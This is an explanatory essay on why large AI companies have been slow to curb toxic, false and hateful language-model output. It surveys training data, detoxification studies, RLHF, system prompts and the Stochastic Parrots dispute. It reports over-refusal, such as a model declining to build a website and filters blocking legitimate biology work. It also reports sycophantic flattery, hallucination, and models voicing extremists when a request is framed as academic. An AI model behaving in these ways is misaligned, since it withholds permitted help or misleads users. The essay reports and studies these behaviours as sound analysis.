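# Why large technology companies have been slow to reduce toxic, false and hateful text from language models

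## How language models come to write toxic and false text

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write. Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI build such models and offer them as chatbots, search tools and writing assistants. The models sometimes write insults, hate speech and confident falsehoods. Critics, including some former employees, say the companies have known this for years and have been slow to act. The companies reply that they do act, that some faults are hard to remove, and that removing them can make a model less useful. Judging these claims requires knowing where the bad text comes from and at what points a company could stop it.

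### Learning from the web

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could follow the text so far, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the company runs the model over text gathered mostly from the web and compares each prediction with the token the page's author wrote. The penalty for a prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token, so it is about 0.7 at *p* = 0.5 and about 4.6 at *p* = 0.01. The training software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty.

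That formula doesn't measure whether text is true or polite. Most pages that contain the words "lightning never strikes the same place" continue with "twice", though the saying is wrong, since lightning hits tall buildings repeatedly. If nine pages in ten complete a sentence one way, a model gets the lowest average penalty by giving that completion a probability of 0.9, even if it is false. The same applies to an insult that forum users like to attach to a nationality. The model learns grammar, geography, myths and abuse in the same way, so it has no separate store of bad text that an engineer could delete.

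Toxic text is a small share of the web, but the web is very large. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) took a million pages from each of three collections that developers use for pretraining and labelled them with the help of a language model. They call a page toxic if it promotes any of five kinds of harm, a broader definition than rudeness or hatred. By that measure, 4.1% of the pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, were toxic. Sexual content made up more than half of these. Pages promoting hatred or violence were only 0.2% of the sample, but that is still two million pages in every billion. The other two collections, C4 and FineWeb, had already gone through keyword filters. They had less toxic text overall (2.1% and 3.9%) but no less hatred and violence (0.3% each).

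A model that has only been pretrained continues a text in the same style and with the same kind of claims. Mendu and colleagues gave Gemma, a Google model, a passage claiming that a vaccine releases "massive doses of the spike protein" in the brain. Gemma continued with a call to stop the vaccines at once, before more people died. This is a good prediction, because the original page very likely continued in the same way.

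Models also produce falsehoods that appeared nowhere in their training text. A model asked for the birthday of someone rarely mentioned in that text may well produce a date, because a date usually follows such a question. A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. More capable models do not automatically hallucinate less, partly because common tests reward guessing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report published in September with the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, compared Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor on factual questions that the model had to answer from memory. The new model declined fewer questions and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

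### Telling the kinds of text apart

Toxic text is rude, abusive or hateful, as in "Only an idiot would ask that." Hateful text is toxic text that attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or a nationality. It can do so without rude words, as in "People from that country are dishonest by nature." According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's February 2025 guidelines have one rule against hateful content aimed at protected groups and another against abuse.

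False text, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", is wrong about the world, whatever its tone. Sycophantic text flatters or agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's good, as when a chatbot tells the author of a muddled first draft, "This is ready to publish." OpenAI asks its models to be polite without telling white lies that go against the user's interest, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), its essay on how the company writes its rules for model behaviour.

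Insults, false statements and flattery require different methods of detection. A program can often detect an insult from the words alone, but it needs the facts to detect a false statement, and it needs some judgment of the work that the chatbot praised to detect flattery. One safeguard will therefore rarely catch all three, and a company can make real progress on insults while its chatbot still invents court cases.

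Whether a sentence is harmful can also depend on its context. If a history teacher asks for a lesson on segregation and the chatbot quotes a slur from a 1950s newspaper, a filter that looks for the word will block the lesson. Mendu and colleagues tried to solve this by separating pages that discuss harm, which they call topical, from pages that promote it. When they checked their labelling method against human experts' judgments, it did worst on this kind of material. The experts disagreed with about a quarter of its labels for pages promoting hatred or violence, and it missed about four in ten of the pages they put in that class. The researchers attribute the errors to pages that report someone else's hateful words. The experts put only 43 of the test pages in the hateful or violent class, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the confusion is plausible.

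Letting all historical text through is risky because people can use the teacher's good reason as a pretext. Anthropic's testers found Mythos 5.1 slightly more likely than its predecessor to speak in the voice of an extremist once the user had called the request an academic or historical exercise. Whether a sentence is acceptable also depends on the conversation. OpenAI's rules forbid abuse by default, but under them the chatbot should generally insult a user who asks it to "roast" them, that is, to insult them for fun.

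### Where a company can step in

Research and data-engineering teams usually choose the pretraining data, which is the earliest chance to reduce toxic and false text. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the sources include Common Crawl, text written by the company's older models, and conversations with ChatGPT users, subject to the users' privacy settings. OpenAI describes the text as "filtered for quality and safety". It mentions keyword rules and classifiers as possible tools against illegal content, but doesn't define safety or say how much text it removed.

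A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how likely readers are to find a text toxic. The best known is Perspective, a free tool that Google's Jigsaw unit built for comment sections. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic used it to test their models' output and to cut harmful training data, according to *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (Tech Brew, 2023), an interview with Jigsaw manager Lucy Vasserman. Jigsaw will close the service on December 31, 2026, and explains on its *Perspective API* site that demand for a standalone tool has fallen.

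*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that toxic pretraining text can make toxicity easier to remove later, so heavier filtering is not always safer. Filtering is also slow to take effect, because a company that discovers a flaw in its data after release usually has to wait for the next model to correct it at the source.

Pretraining produces a program that continues documents. Fine-tuning, further training on chosen examples or ratings, turns it into one that answers questions. First, staff or contractors write example conversations for it to imitate. The company then uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes two or more replies to the same request and a person picks the better one. The company uses many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer, and then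 adjusts the language model towards replies that get high scores from the reward model. The language model becomes more polite if raters pass over rude replies, but it also learns to flatter if they tend to pick replies that praise them. The company may not notice the flattery, because the scores go up either way.

Raters need instructions on what counts as "better". OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of its rules, was meant to guide researchers and data labelers. The rules have since become a company-wide document. OpenAI says that dozens of people have contributed text and that research, product, safety, policy, legal and communications staff all give input. Anthropic trains its Claude models towards what it calls a constitution, a long description of the character it wants them to have. Many people commented on that text, but Anthropic names one employee, Amanda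 Askell, as its primary author.

People do less of the rating than they used to. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, only human judgments were usable at first, but models later became good enough to supply cheaper ones. Anthropic still pays outside workers to choose between replies and to try to provoke bad ones. But according to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude also writes training conversations and ranks possible responses in light of the constitution. OpenAI trains its newest models to reason before they reply, which, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), allows them to follow the company's written policies.

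Training changes how a model tends to behave, but doesn't guarantee that behavior. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models still break its own rules. For instance, real users bring up more situations than any training can cover, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then fail in a new situation. Anthropic calls its training methods "imperfect and imprecise". These explanations are plausible, but they deserve some caution because companies have an interest in describing their failures as technical.

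The system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message, is much quicker to change. The team that runs the product can usually rewrite it in an afternoon. Anthropic sent Claude Fable 5.1 harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, first with no system prompt and then with one nearly identical to that used on claude.ai, its chatbot site. Harmless responses rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, so failures fell to about an eleventh of their earlier rate. Over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, rose from zero to 0.34%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the requests covered matters such as illegal drugs as well as abusive text, so the figures do not measure toxicity specifically, but they suggest that a few paragraphs of instructions can prevent many harmful responses.

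In June 2026, Anthropic had found that its new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than before and had room to improve on child safety. It addressed most of these problems by updating the system prompt, and left the fixes in training to future models. The update doesn't automatically cover products that outside firms build on Claude, because those firms write their own system prompts and Anthropic can only encourage them to include similar safeguards.

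Separate programs called filters can check the user's message before it reaches the model and the model's reply before it reaches the user, and either filter can block the exchange. A safety or policy team usually sets the thresholds. Stricter thresholds block more harmful text, but also more harmless text, such as history lessons. Anthropic and OpenAI both ran their main tests of harmful requests without these filters, so the published failure rates describe the model alone. Ordinary users should see fewer failures than those rates suggest.

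The last resort is to withdraw the product or go back to an earlier version. Senior executives normally make that decision, because it costs revenue and amounts to a public admission that something went wrong. It works only while the company runs the model on its own computers, because nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded.

Outsiders can observe some of these points much better than others. Anyone can see when a company withdraws a product, and users sometimes get a chatbot to reveal its system prompt, but outsiders can see little of the training. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, noted that Anthropic disclosed little about how it built Claude Fable 5 when it released the model in June 2026.

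### Difficulty, priority or disagreement

The companies' own documents support more than one explanation of why bad text survives. They most readily mention technical difficulty, but OpenAI also means to allow some of the text that critics want removed. It writes that models often work where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) it promised users freedom to explore and debate "without arbitrary restrictions".

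Company priorities also play a part. Anthropic concedes in its constitution that competition and limited time and resources shape its efforts to do right by the world. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists both preventing serious harm to people and protecting the company "from legal and reputational harm" among its goals. These two goals often call for the same action, but they may not when a harm attracts no publicity or when an embarrassing screenshot has hurt nobody.

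Harmful text may persist because it is technically difficult to prevent, because preventing it is a low priority, or because people disagree about what to remove. The way a fault ends can help to tell these explanations apart. If a company fixes it by editing a system prompt the day after newspapers report it, the company already had the means and had not used them. If the fault comes back in model after model despite retraining, technical difficulty is a more believable explanation. Sometimes staff had already reviewed that kind of answer and approved it, which suggests disagreement about what to remove.

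## Experiments on removing toxic text and what removal costs

Researchers have been measuring toxic output and trying to reduce it since at least 2020, and their results can help test whether companies have been slow simply because the problem is hard. The four most relevant studies date from 2020 to early 2022. Their models are obsolete and their scores do not describe any current chatbot, but the studies show what a company could have known before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

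### Measuring how often a model turns toxic

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested whether ordinary web text could prompt a model to write abusive text. They took English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them from 0 to 1 with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. Toxic here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. They counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. This produced about 99,000 prompts, of which some 22,000 were toxic on their own and 77,000 were not.

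Each model continued each prompt 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time. The researchers took the highest toxicity score for each prompt and averaged these scores over all prompts to get the "expected maximum toxicity". They also measured the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation. If 24 continuations score 0.1 and one scores 0.8, the prompt has a maximum of 0.8 and counts toward that share.

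A company whose chatbot answers millions of people cannot judge it by a typical reply. Suppose 2% of a model's replies are toxic and each reply is independent of the others. The chance that 25 replies in a row are harmless is 0.98^25, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one toxic reply is about 40%. Over 100 replies, it is about 87%.

GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 on the toxic prompts and 0.52 on the others. In 25 tries per prompt, it wrote something toxic at least once for 87% of the toxic prompts and half of the non-toxic ones. GPT-2, a far smaller model from a year earlier, scored almost the same, so scale alone had not helped. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a 50% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries would mean that about 2.7% of continuations were toxic. The true average was higher, because some prompts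 were riskier than others. The researchers had also deliberately picked a far higher share of borderline sentences than the web contains, so none of these figures estimates what a normal user would have seen.

The team then looked for the source in the training data. By Perspective's measure, 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data were toxic, compared with 2.1% in a public imitation of that dataset. OpenAI had blocked a list of offensive Reddit forums when it gathered the pages, but at least 40,000 documents had also appeared on The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had quarantined by 2020, and 4,000 on WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned. Gehman and colleagues also objected to choosing pages by their popularity on Reddit, because its users are disproportionately male. The Stochastic Parrots paper developed this concern about web data further the next year.

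A model can also end up more toxic than its data. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 write stories from harmless prompts. The stories had an average Perspective toxicity score of about 0.21, compared with 0.13 for samples of the training text. GPT-2's probabilities were flatter than the real word frequencies, so it picked rare words, including abusive ones, too often. As part of the remedy, the researchers stopped the model from choosing among the least likely tenth of its options, which reduced toxicity on ordinary prompts without any new training.

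### How far detoxification had come by 2021

Detoxification means any method meant to make a model write less toxic text. Gehman and colleagues tried several on GPT-2. The most obvious one, banning a list of swearwords and slurs, only cut the share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation from 48% to 43%. Training the model further on non-toxic pages, drawn from a set of only about 150,000, cut it to 23%. PPLM, which uses a classifier to steer the model's internal state away from toxic wording as it writes, had the lowest share, at 17%. But it took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2, which is too slow for most products. Because of the computation involved, the researchers generated only ten continuations per prompt with PPLM instead of 25. That gave it fewer chances to produce a toxic one, which explains part of its advantage.

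A year later, in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind, Google's sister company, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on C4, the keyword-filtered web collection. They retrained it on versions of C4 that excluded every document above a chosen Perspective score. The strictest threshold left only 22% of the documents. They also tried an output filter that needs no retraining. A separate classifier scores the model's continuation, and if the score is too high, the model tries again, up to a total of four attempts. If none passes, the program returns the least toxic one.

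The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The upper rows are Gehman and colleagues' results and the lower rows are DeepMind's.

| Model and method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untreated | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-2, banned words | 43% | 81% |
| GPT-2, further training on non-toxic pages | 23% | 59% |
| GPT-2, PPLM (ten tries) | 17% | 49% |
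| DeepMind model, untreated | 44% | 87% |
| DeepMind model, strictest data filter | 17% | 41% |
| DeepMind model, output filter | 5% | 31% |
| DeepMind model, both filters | 1% | 8% |

On non-toxic prompts, the output filter reduced toxicity far more than the strictest data filter did. A company could have added it to a finished model, using up to four times as much computation per reply. By September 2021, companies therefore had a fairly cheap way to remove much of the toxicity that the classifier measured.

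Welbl and colleagues did not trust Perspective's scores, because the tool was made for forum comments and was now being used on fragments of machine text. They showed continuations to paid raters, at least three for each. The raters broadly confirmed the progress, since models with lower average Perspective scores also received lower average toxicity ratings from them. But after the strongest treatments, the raters judged most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. In the model with the strictest data filter, 30% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A company that kept lowering the score past that point might have removed harmless mentions of gay people and very little abuse.

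The raters did not agree very well with each other either, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is normal for this kind of work. Some apparent classifier errors reflect disagreement among people about what is rude.

### Who bore the cost of cleaner text

Removing toxic text from the training data made the DeepMind model worse at predicting language in general. With the strictest filter, the 1.4-billion-parameter model predicted web text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50% to 35%. Raters saw little difference in grammar or sense, so a user might not have noticed the decline.

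Removing toxic text worsened the model's predictions more for text about female actors than for text about male actors, although the untreated model had predicted both equally well. Predictions also worsened more for African American English than for what linguists call White-aligned English.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction penalty. Perplexity is in effect the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so a higher figure means worse prediction. They used harmless tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, so differences in subject could not explain differences in perplexity. They also collected harmless tweets containing words such as "gay"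 or "Muslim".

PPLM multiplied GPT-2's perplexity by 2.1 on the harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. Stronger settings widened the gap. Before treatment, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. Under the strongest setting of a method called GeDi, it was almost 400 times as high, though no company would release a model in that state. Crowdworkers who compared continuations found that every treated model tended to go off topic when the prompt was in African American English.

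All four methods learn from comments that people have labeled as toxic or not, and those labels caused the problem. Raters who don't know African American English often misread it as rude. Much abuse also targets minorities, so the words for those minorities appear in toxic comments far more often than chance would predict. A classifier trained on such labels learns to treat the word "Muslim" as a sign of toxicity, and the language model learns to avoid it. The paper mentions Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

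Speakers of African American English seem to have received less abuse after filtering, along with worse service. Welbl and colleagues prompted their model with tweets in African American English and White-aligned English and asked people to judge the replies. Perspective still gave higher toxicity scores to replies to African American English after filtering, but the human raters found no such gap. Toxicity had fallen for both groups, from 0.11 to 0.02 for African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned English. The samples were small, with 100 replies in each group.

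Neither team thought the damage was inevitable. Xu and colleagues recommended better labelling, which they noted would cost more, and said that methods for correcting biased data were "still far from perfect". This was a real technical obstacle, but a company with Google's budget could have partly overcome it by paying raters who knew the dialects.

Such damage is hard to detect because an output filter could block nearly all text on a subject while barely changing the average penalty per token, a company's usual measure of quality. Welbl and colleagues proved that a filter that lets through at least a fraction ε of the model's texts raises this penalty by at most −ln(ε)/*n* on a text of *n* tokens. If a filter passes only one in a hundred texts on some topic, the penalty on a 100-token text rises by at most 4.6/100, or about 0.05, which is easy to miss beside an average of about 2.4.

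### InstructGPT and the instruction to be respectful

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 with RLHF instead of filtering. About 40 contractors wrote example replies and ranked other replies from best to worst. The resulting model, InstructGPT, followed instructions so much better that raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising a given text, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

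The gain on toxicity was smaller and depended on the prompt. On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt also told it to be respectful. Without that instruction the two were about equal, and when told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much worse. This is probably because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions and had done little to make its output decent by default. According to the paper, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they ranked replies for training, and left the question of when a model should refuse to later work. In the final tests, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what it "really" cared about.

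One intermediate version, trained on the contractors' examples but not on their rankings, was the least toxic model and the one raters liked least. The researchers suspected that it wrote very short or broken text, since a model that writes almost nothing will do well on a toxicity test.

Expense was not much of an obstacle. The full training of InstructGPT added less than 2% to the computing used for GPT-3, taking 60 petaflop/s-days compared with 3,640 (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations a second). Those figures exclude the contractors' pay, but the researchers say the data also cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3. Money did limit the quality of the labels. OpenAI paid for only one contractor's opinion on most comparisons, although contractors agreed with each other just 73% of the time. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*,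 which announced in early 2022 that these models were now the default for its customers, says they had been in beta for more than a year.

### Harmful replies and needless refusals since 2025

Newer research suggests that an instruction works only on a model that has learned to follow instructions. *UniDetox* (2025) tested detoxification on three models of about seven billion parameters, including Meta's OPT and LLaMA 2. Placing a safety instruction before the prompt had a limited effect on OPT, failed on the other two and made the writing more repetitive. Brief training on text generated from the much older GPT-2 XL reduced toxicity in all three, with the same settings for each model. The versions tested had probably not been trained as assistants, unlike the Claude models that respond well to a system prompt.

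The side effect of making assistants safer that now gets most attention is over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B, that declined to make a website because it would contain "debatable content". The study compared 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. If making a model safer always made it less helpful, the correlation would be clearly negative, because models that refused more harmless requests would comply with fewer harmful ones. But with only 21 models, the data are compatible with a true correlation as strong as −0.4. The study also compared models from different companies, so it doesn't show that a company can make a given model safer without making it refuse more harmless requests.

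Experiments on single models have found that safety training has drawbacks. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that most models that reason before they answer become noticeably prone to refusing harmless requests after safety training. It tested two existing methods, SafeChain and R2D. SafeChain refused fewer harmless requests but gave limited protection, while R2D reliably refused harmful requests but also refused many harmless ones. The paper's own method still refused some harmless requests.

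The companies' recent reports are also mixed. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at both handling unsafe requests and avoiding needless refusals. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has a high rate of harmless replies and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In one set of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that its smaller Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic says its September model, Mythos 5.1, rarely over-refused but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor in November.

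Fable 5.1's harmless-response rate is 94.67% without a system prompt and 99.53% with one. By the repeated-sampling calculation, if replies are independent, somebody who sends 25 harmful requests has a 75% chance of getting at least one harmful reply without the system prompt and an 11% chance with it. Neither rate measures toxicity alone, so they don't belong in the table above. The companies write and mark their own tests. OpenAI uses a program to grade the replies, and one of its two main measures is whether a reply was "not unsafe", which a rude but permitted answer could pass. OpenAI has added a harder set of "challenge" requests to measure further progress.

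Companies will accept a lot of over-refusal when a harm frightens them enough. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its biology and cybersecurity filters blocked so much legitimate work that the model refused about 35% of the tasks in one outside test. By August, Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Slurs do less damage than pathogens, so it is reasonable to set different thresholds for them. But companies choose these thresholds, and Anthropic changed the one for biology substantially in about two months.

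The evidence is weaker for languages other than English. The three studies of detoxification from 2020 and 2021 used only English, and more than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was English. In 2021 Perspective offered toxicity scores in just six other languages, so most of the world's languages lacked even a flawed classifier. InstructGPT did follow some instructions in French and other languages that were rare in its fine-tuning data, which suggests that part of the training carries over. Anthropic's average over seven languages can hide a poor result in one of them, and the company warns that Claude's output quality "varies by language".

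### What companies could have fixed, and when

OpenAI gave Gehman and colleagues access to GPT-3 for their tests, so by late 2020 it could easily have known that the model produced abusive text after harmless prompts. Word lists did not solve the problem, but modest further training on clean pages halved the rate of abusive output in GPT-2. By September 2021 DeepMind had an output filter that cut the failure rate on non-toxic prompts from 44% to 5%, and its researchers had told Jigsaw that text about minorities was being wrongly flagged as toxic. By early 2022 OpenAI had shown that fine-tuning on human ratings cost little compared with pretraining, and that instructing the tuned model to be respectful made it less toxic.

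From then on, a company that ran its own models could not plausibly claim that it had no way to reduce unprovoked abuse, though it could say that the available methods were crude. A filter using the labels available in 2021 would have treated some ordinary speech by Black and gay users as offensive, so a company could defend waiting for better labels if it was paying someone to make them.

Technical difficulty is a much stronger defence of the companies' slowness for requests whose harm depends on context, for languages with little training data, and for the last fraction of a percent of harmful text. InstructGPT's makers could not settle when a model should refuse, and the classifiers of 2021 could not distinguish an insult from a mention of one. Anthropic's September 2026 model handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than the models before it, even though the company had years more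 experience and far better tools.

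## What the Stochastic Parrots paper argued

By late 2020, Google also had a warning from its own staff. Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, had drafted a paper with several colleagues on the risks of ever larger language models. Google objected to the draft, and the dispute ended with Gebru's departure. The final version came out in March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). It lists four authors, one under the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In the slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022), Bender credited Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead, and three researchers missing from the published list.

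The paper surveys earlier studies and reports no new experiments. The draft had 128 references, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). An academic who saw it after submission found it "middle of the road", according to a news report quoted in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*. Most of the problems the paper describes were already known. Bender and colleagues collected them and asked whether the field should keep building bigger models before dealing with them.

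### The cost of scale

Bender and colleagues use "size" to mean both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. In 2019, Google's BERT had 340 million parameters and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. By early 2021, Google's Switch-C had about 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes.

Growth on this scale takes energy and money, and the paper draws its main figures from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues. They estimated that training one translation model with neural architecture search, which automatically looks for the best model design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. They also estimated that raising a standard translation score by 0.1 points cost about $150,000 in computing.

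Bender and colleagues also argue that few groups can afford such research and that the people most exposed to climate change seldom benefit from it. They ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives to bear the environmental harm from English models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

### Why more web text doesn't bring in more viewpoints

Bender and colleagues argue that even a very large sample of the web does not include everyone's views, because people drop out at every stage of collection. Young people and people in rich countries are overrepresented online to begin with. Harassment then drives some users away, and the paper cites cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the accounts that sent them.

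The way the text is collected narrows the sample further. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training data by following links from Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were under 30. A blog where older people discuss age discrimination has few incoming links, so a crawler is likely to miss it. Filters then remove more text. The makers of C4 threw out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual. The list included "twink", a word common on sites that gay people run for each other.

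"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concludes that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the training data than in the population. This is plausible, but the argument is mostly about who writes online, and the paper gives no figures comparing the views in the data with those of the public.

Training text also becomes outdated. Movements such as Black Lives Matter change how people talk about events, but a model trained on older text may keep the earlier wording. The paper calls this risk "value-lock". Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up.

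Bender and colleagues' first remedy is for developers to budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as that budget covers. Applied strictly, this rule would probably have prevented GPT-3. A team that gathers text without recording what is in it incurs "documentation debt" once the dataset is too large to document afterwards. Nobody can then trace a harmful output to its source or hold anyone responsible for it.

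### Fluent text without understanding

A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. Bender and colleagues argue that because training text contains only the forms, a model trained on it has no access to meaning. They cite studies in which researchers removed accidental clues from reading tests and found that the models had been relying on those clues. They call a program that strings words together by probability, "without any reference to meaning", a "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means governed by chance). They also worry that researchers were spending years trying to beat such tests without getting closer to machines that understand language.

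"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that people make sense of words by imagining a speaker who knows something and wants to communicate it. They do this automatically, even when no such speaker exists, so fluent machine text seems more trustworthy than it is.

This makes toxic and false output more harmful. Members of a group that a model insults may be hurt, while other readers may absorb the stereotype. The text can also end up on the web and in the next model's training data. Extremists could fill a recruitment forum with invented supporters, and the paper cites a study in which GPT-3 wrote convincingly as a conspiracy theorist. Fluency can hide mistakes too. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". Most of the harms in the paper were forecasts, though, because few members of the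 public had used a large language model when it was published.

### What the paper recommended

Bender and colleagues mainly asked researchers to plan before they build, for example by holding a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. They also wanted developers to consult people whom a model might harm, choose training text deliberately and report energy use.

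The paper asks researchers to "carefully weigh these risks" while they pursue larger models, but it does not call for a ban. It concedes that such models can help people, for instance by improving automatic captions for deaf viewers. It suggests looking for other ways to get those benefits, or watermarking machine-written text so that software can detect it.

### Google's objections about energy and bias

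Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the draft "ignored too much relevant research". He meant recent work on making models more energy-efficient and on reducing bias. Bender replied that she was "very open" to adding references and that the conference would review the paper anyway.

It was too strong to say that the paper "ignored" the work on energy. The published version cites several methods for shrinking models, and MIT Technology Review found that the draft also mentioned efforts to reduce their size and the computing they need. But the 284-tonne figure was badly wrong. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) put the emissions from Google's search at 3.2 tonnes, about 88 times lower. Strubell's team had assumed that Google tested full-size models during the search, when it had used a small stand-in task. That mistake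 made the estimate almost 19 times too high for an average organization, and Google's efficient chips and data centers account for the rest of the gap. The search also had to be run only once, since other models could reuse the design.

Dean co-authored this correction, which came out in April 2021, too late for Bender and colleagues to cite. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders could hardly have spotted the error, though some of the draft's authors worked at Google and might have been able to ask.

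The same study shows that training could emit a lot of carbon dioxide. OpenAI trained GPT-3 for 14.8 days on about 10,000 chips, each drawing an average of 330 watts. With another 10% for the data center's overhead, training used roughly 1,290 megawatt-hours. At the American average of 0.429 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, it emitted about 550 tonnes, nearly twice the discredited figure.

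Google's Switch Transformer had more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-3, but training it emitted only 72 tonnes because it uses a tiny fraction of its parameters for each token. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to emissions. Patterson and colleagues also note that 550 tonnes is about what a passenger jet emits on three round trips between San Francisco and New York, and that training four large models used less than 0.005% of Google's annual energy. These figures cover only the final training runs of models from 2020 or earlier. According to both papers, answering users' queries can take more energy than training.

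Dean's objection about bias is stronger. Bender and colleagues discuss at length how to measure bias but say little about reducing it. They cite Gehman and colleagues' finding that harmless prompts can lead to toxic text, but not the detoxification methods that the same study tested. A reviewer could reasonably have asked for a paragraph on these methods. It would not have overturned the argument, because the methods of the time were crude and did the most damage to text by and about minorities, much as Bender and colleagues had feared word filters would. Patterson and colleagues, including Dean, wrote that the Stochastic Parrots paper raises "several legitimate issues".

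### Whether size was the right target

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg endorsed most of the paper but thought the question in its title was the wrong one. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), he argued that small models can also be wasteful, opaque and racist, so a debate about size might persuade people that small models are safe. The toxicity tests support his argument, since GPT-2 did almost as badly as the far larger GPT-3.

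Gebru replied on social media that the paper counts the amount of data as part of a model's size, and its introduction does define size that way. Goldberg answered that the paper then shows only that a lot of data does not guarantee diversity, and gives no reason to think that a lot of good data would be harmful. He is right about diversity but goes too far when he writes that none of the paper's concerns is about model size. The paper cites evidence that larger models are more likely to reveal personal information from their training text, and its case for documentation depends on large datasets being harder to check.

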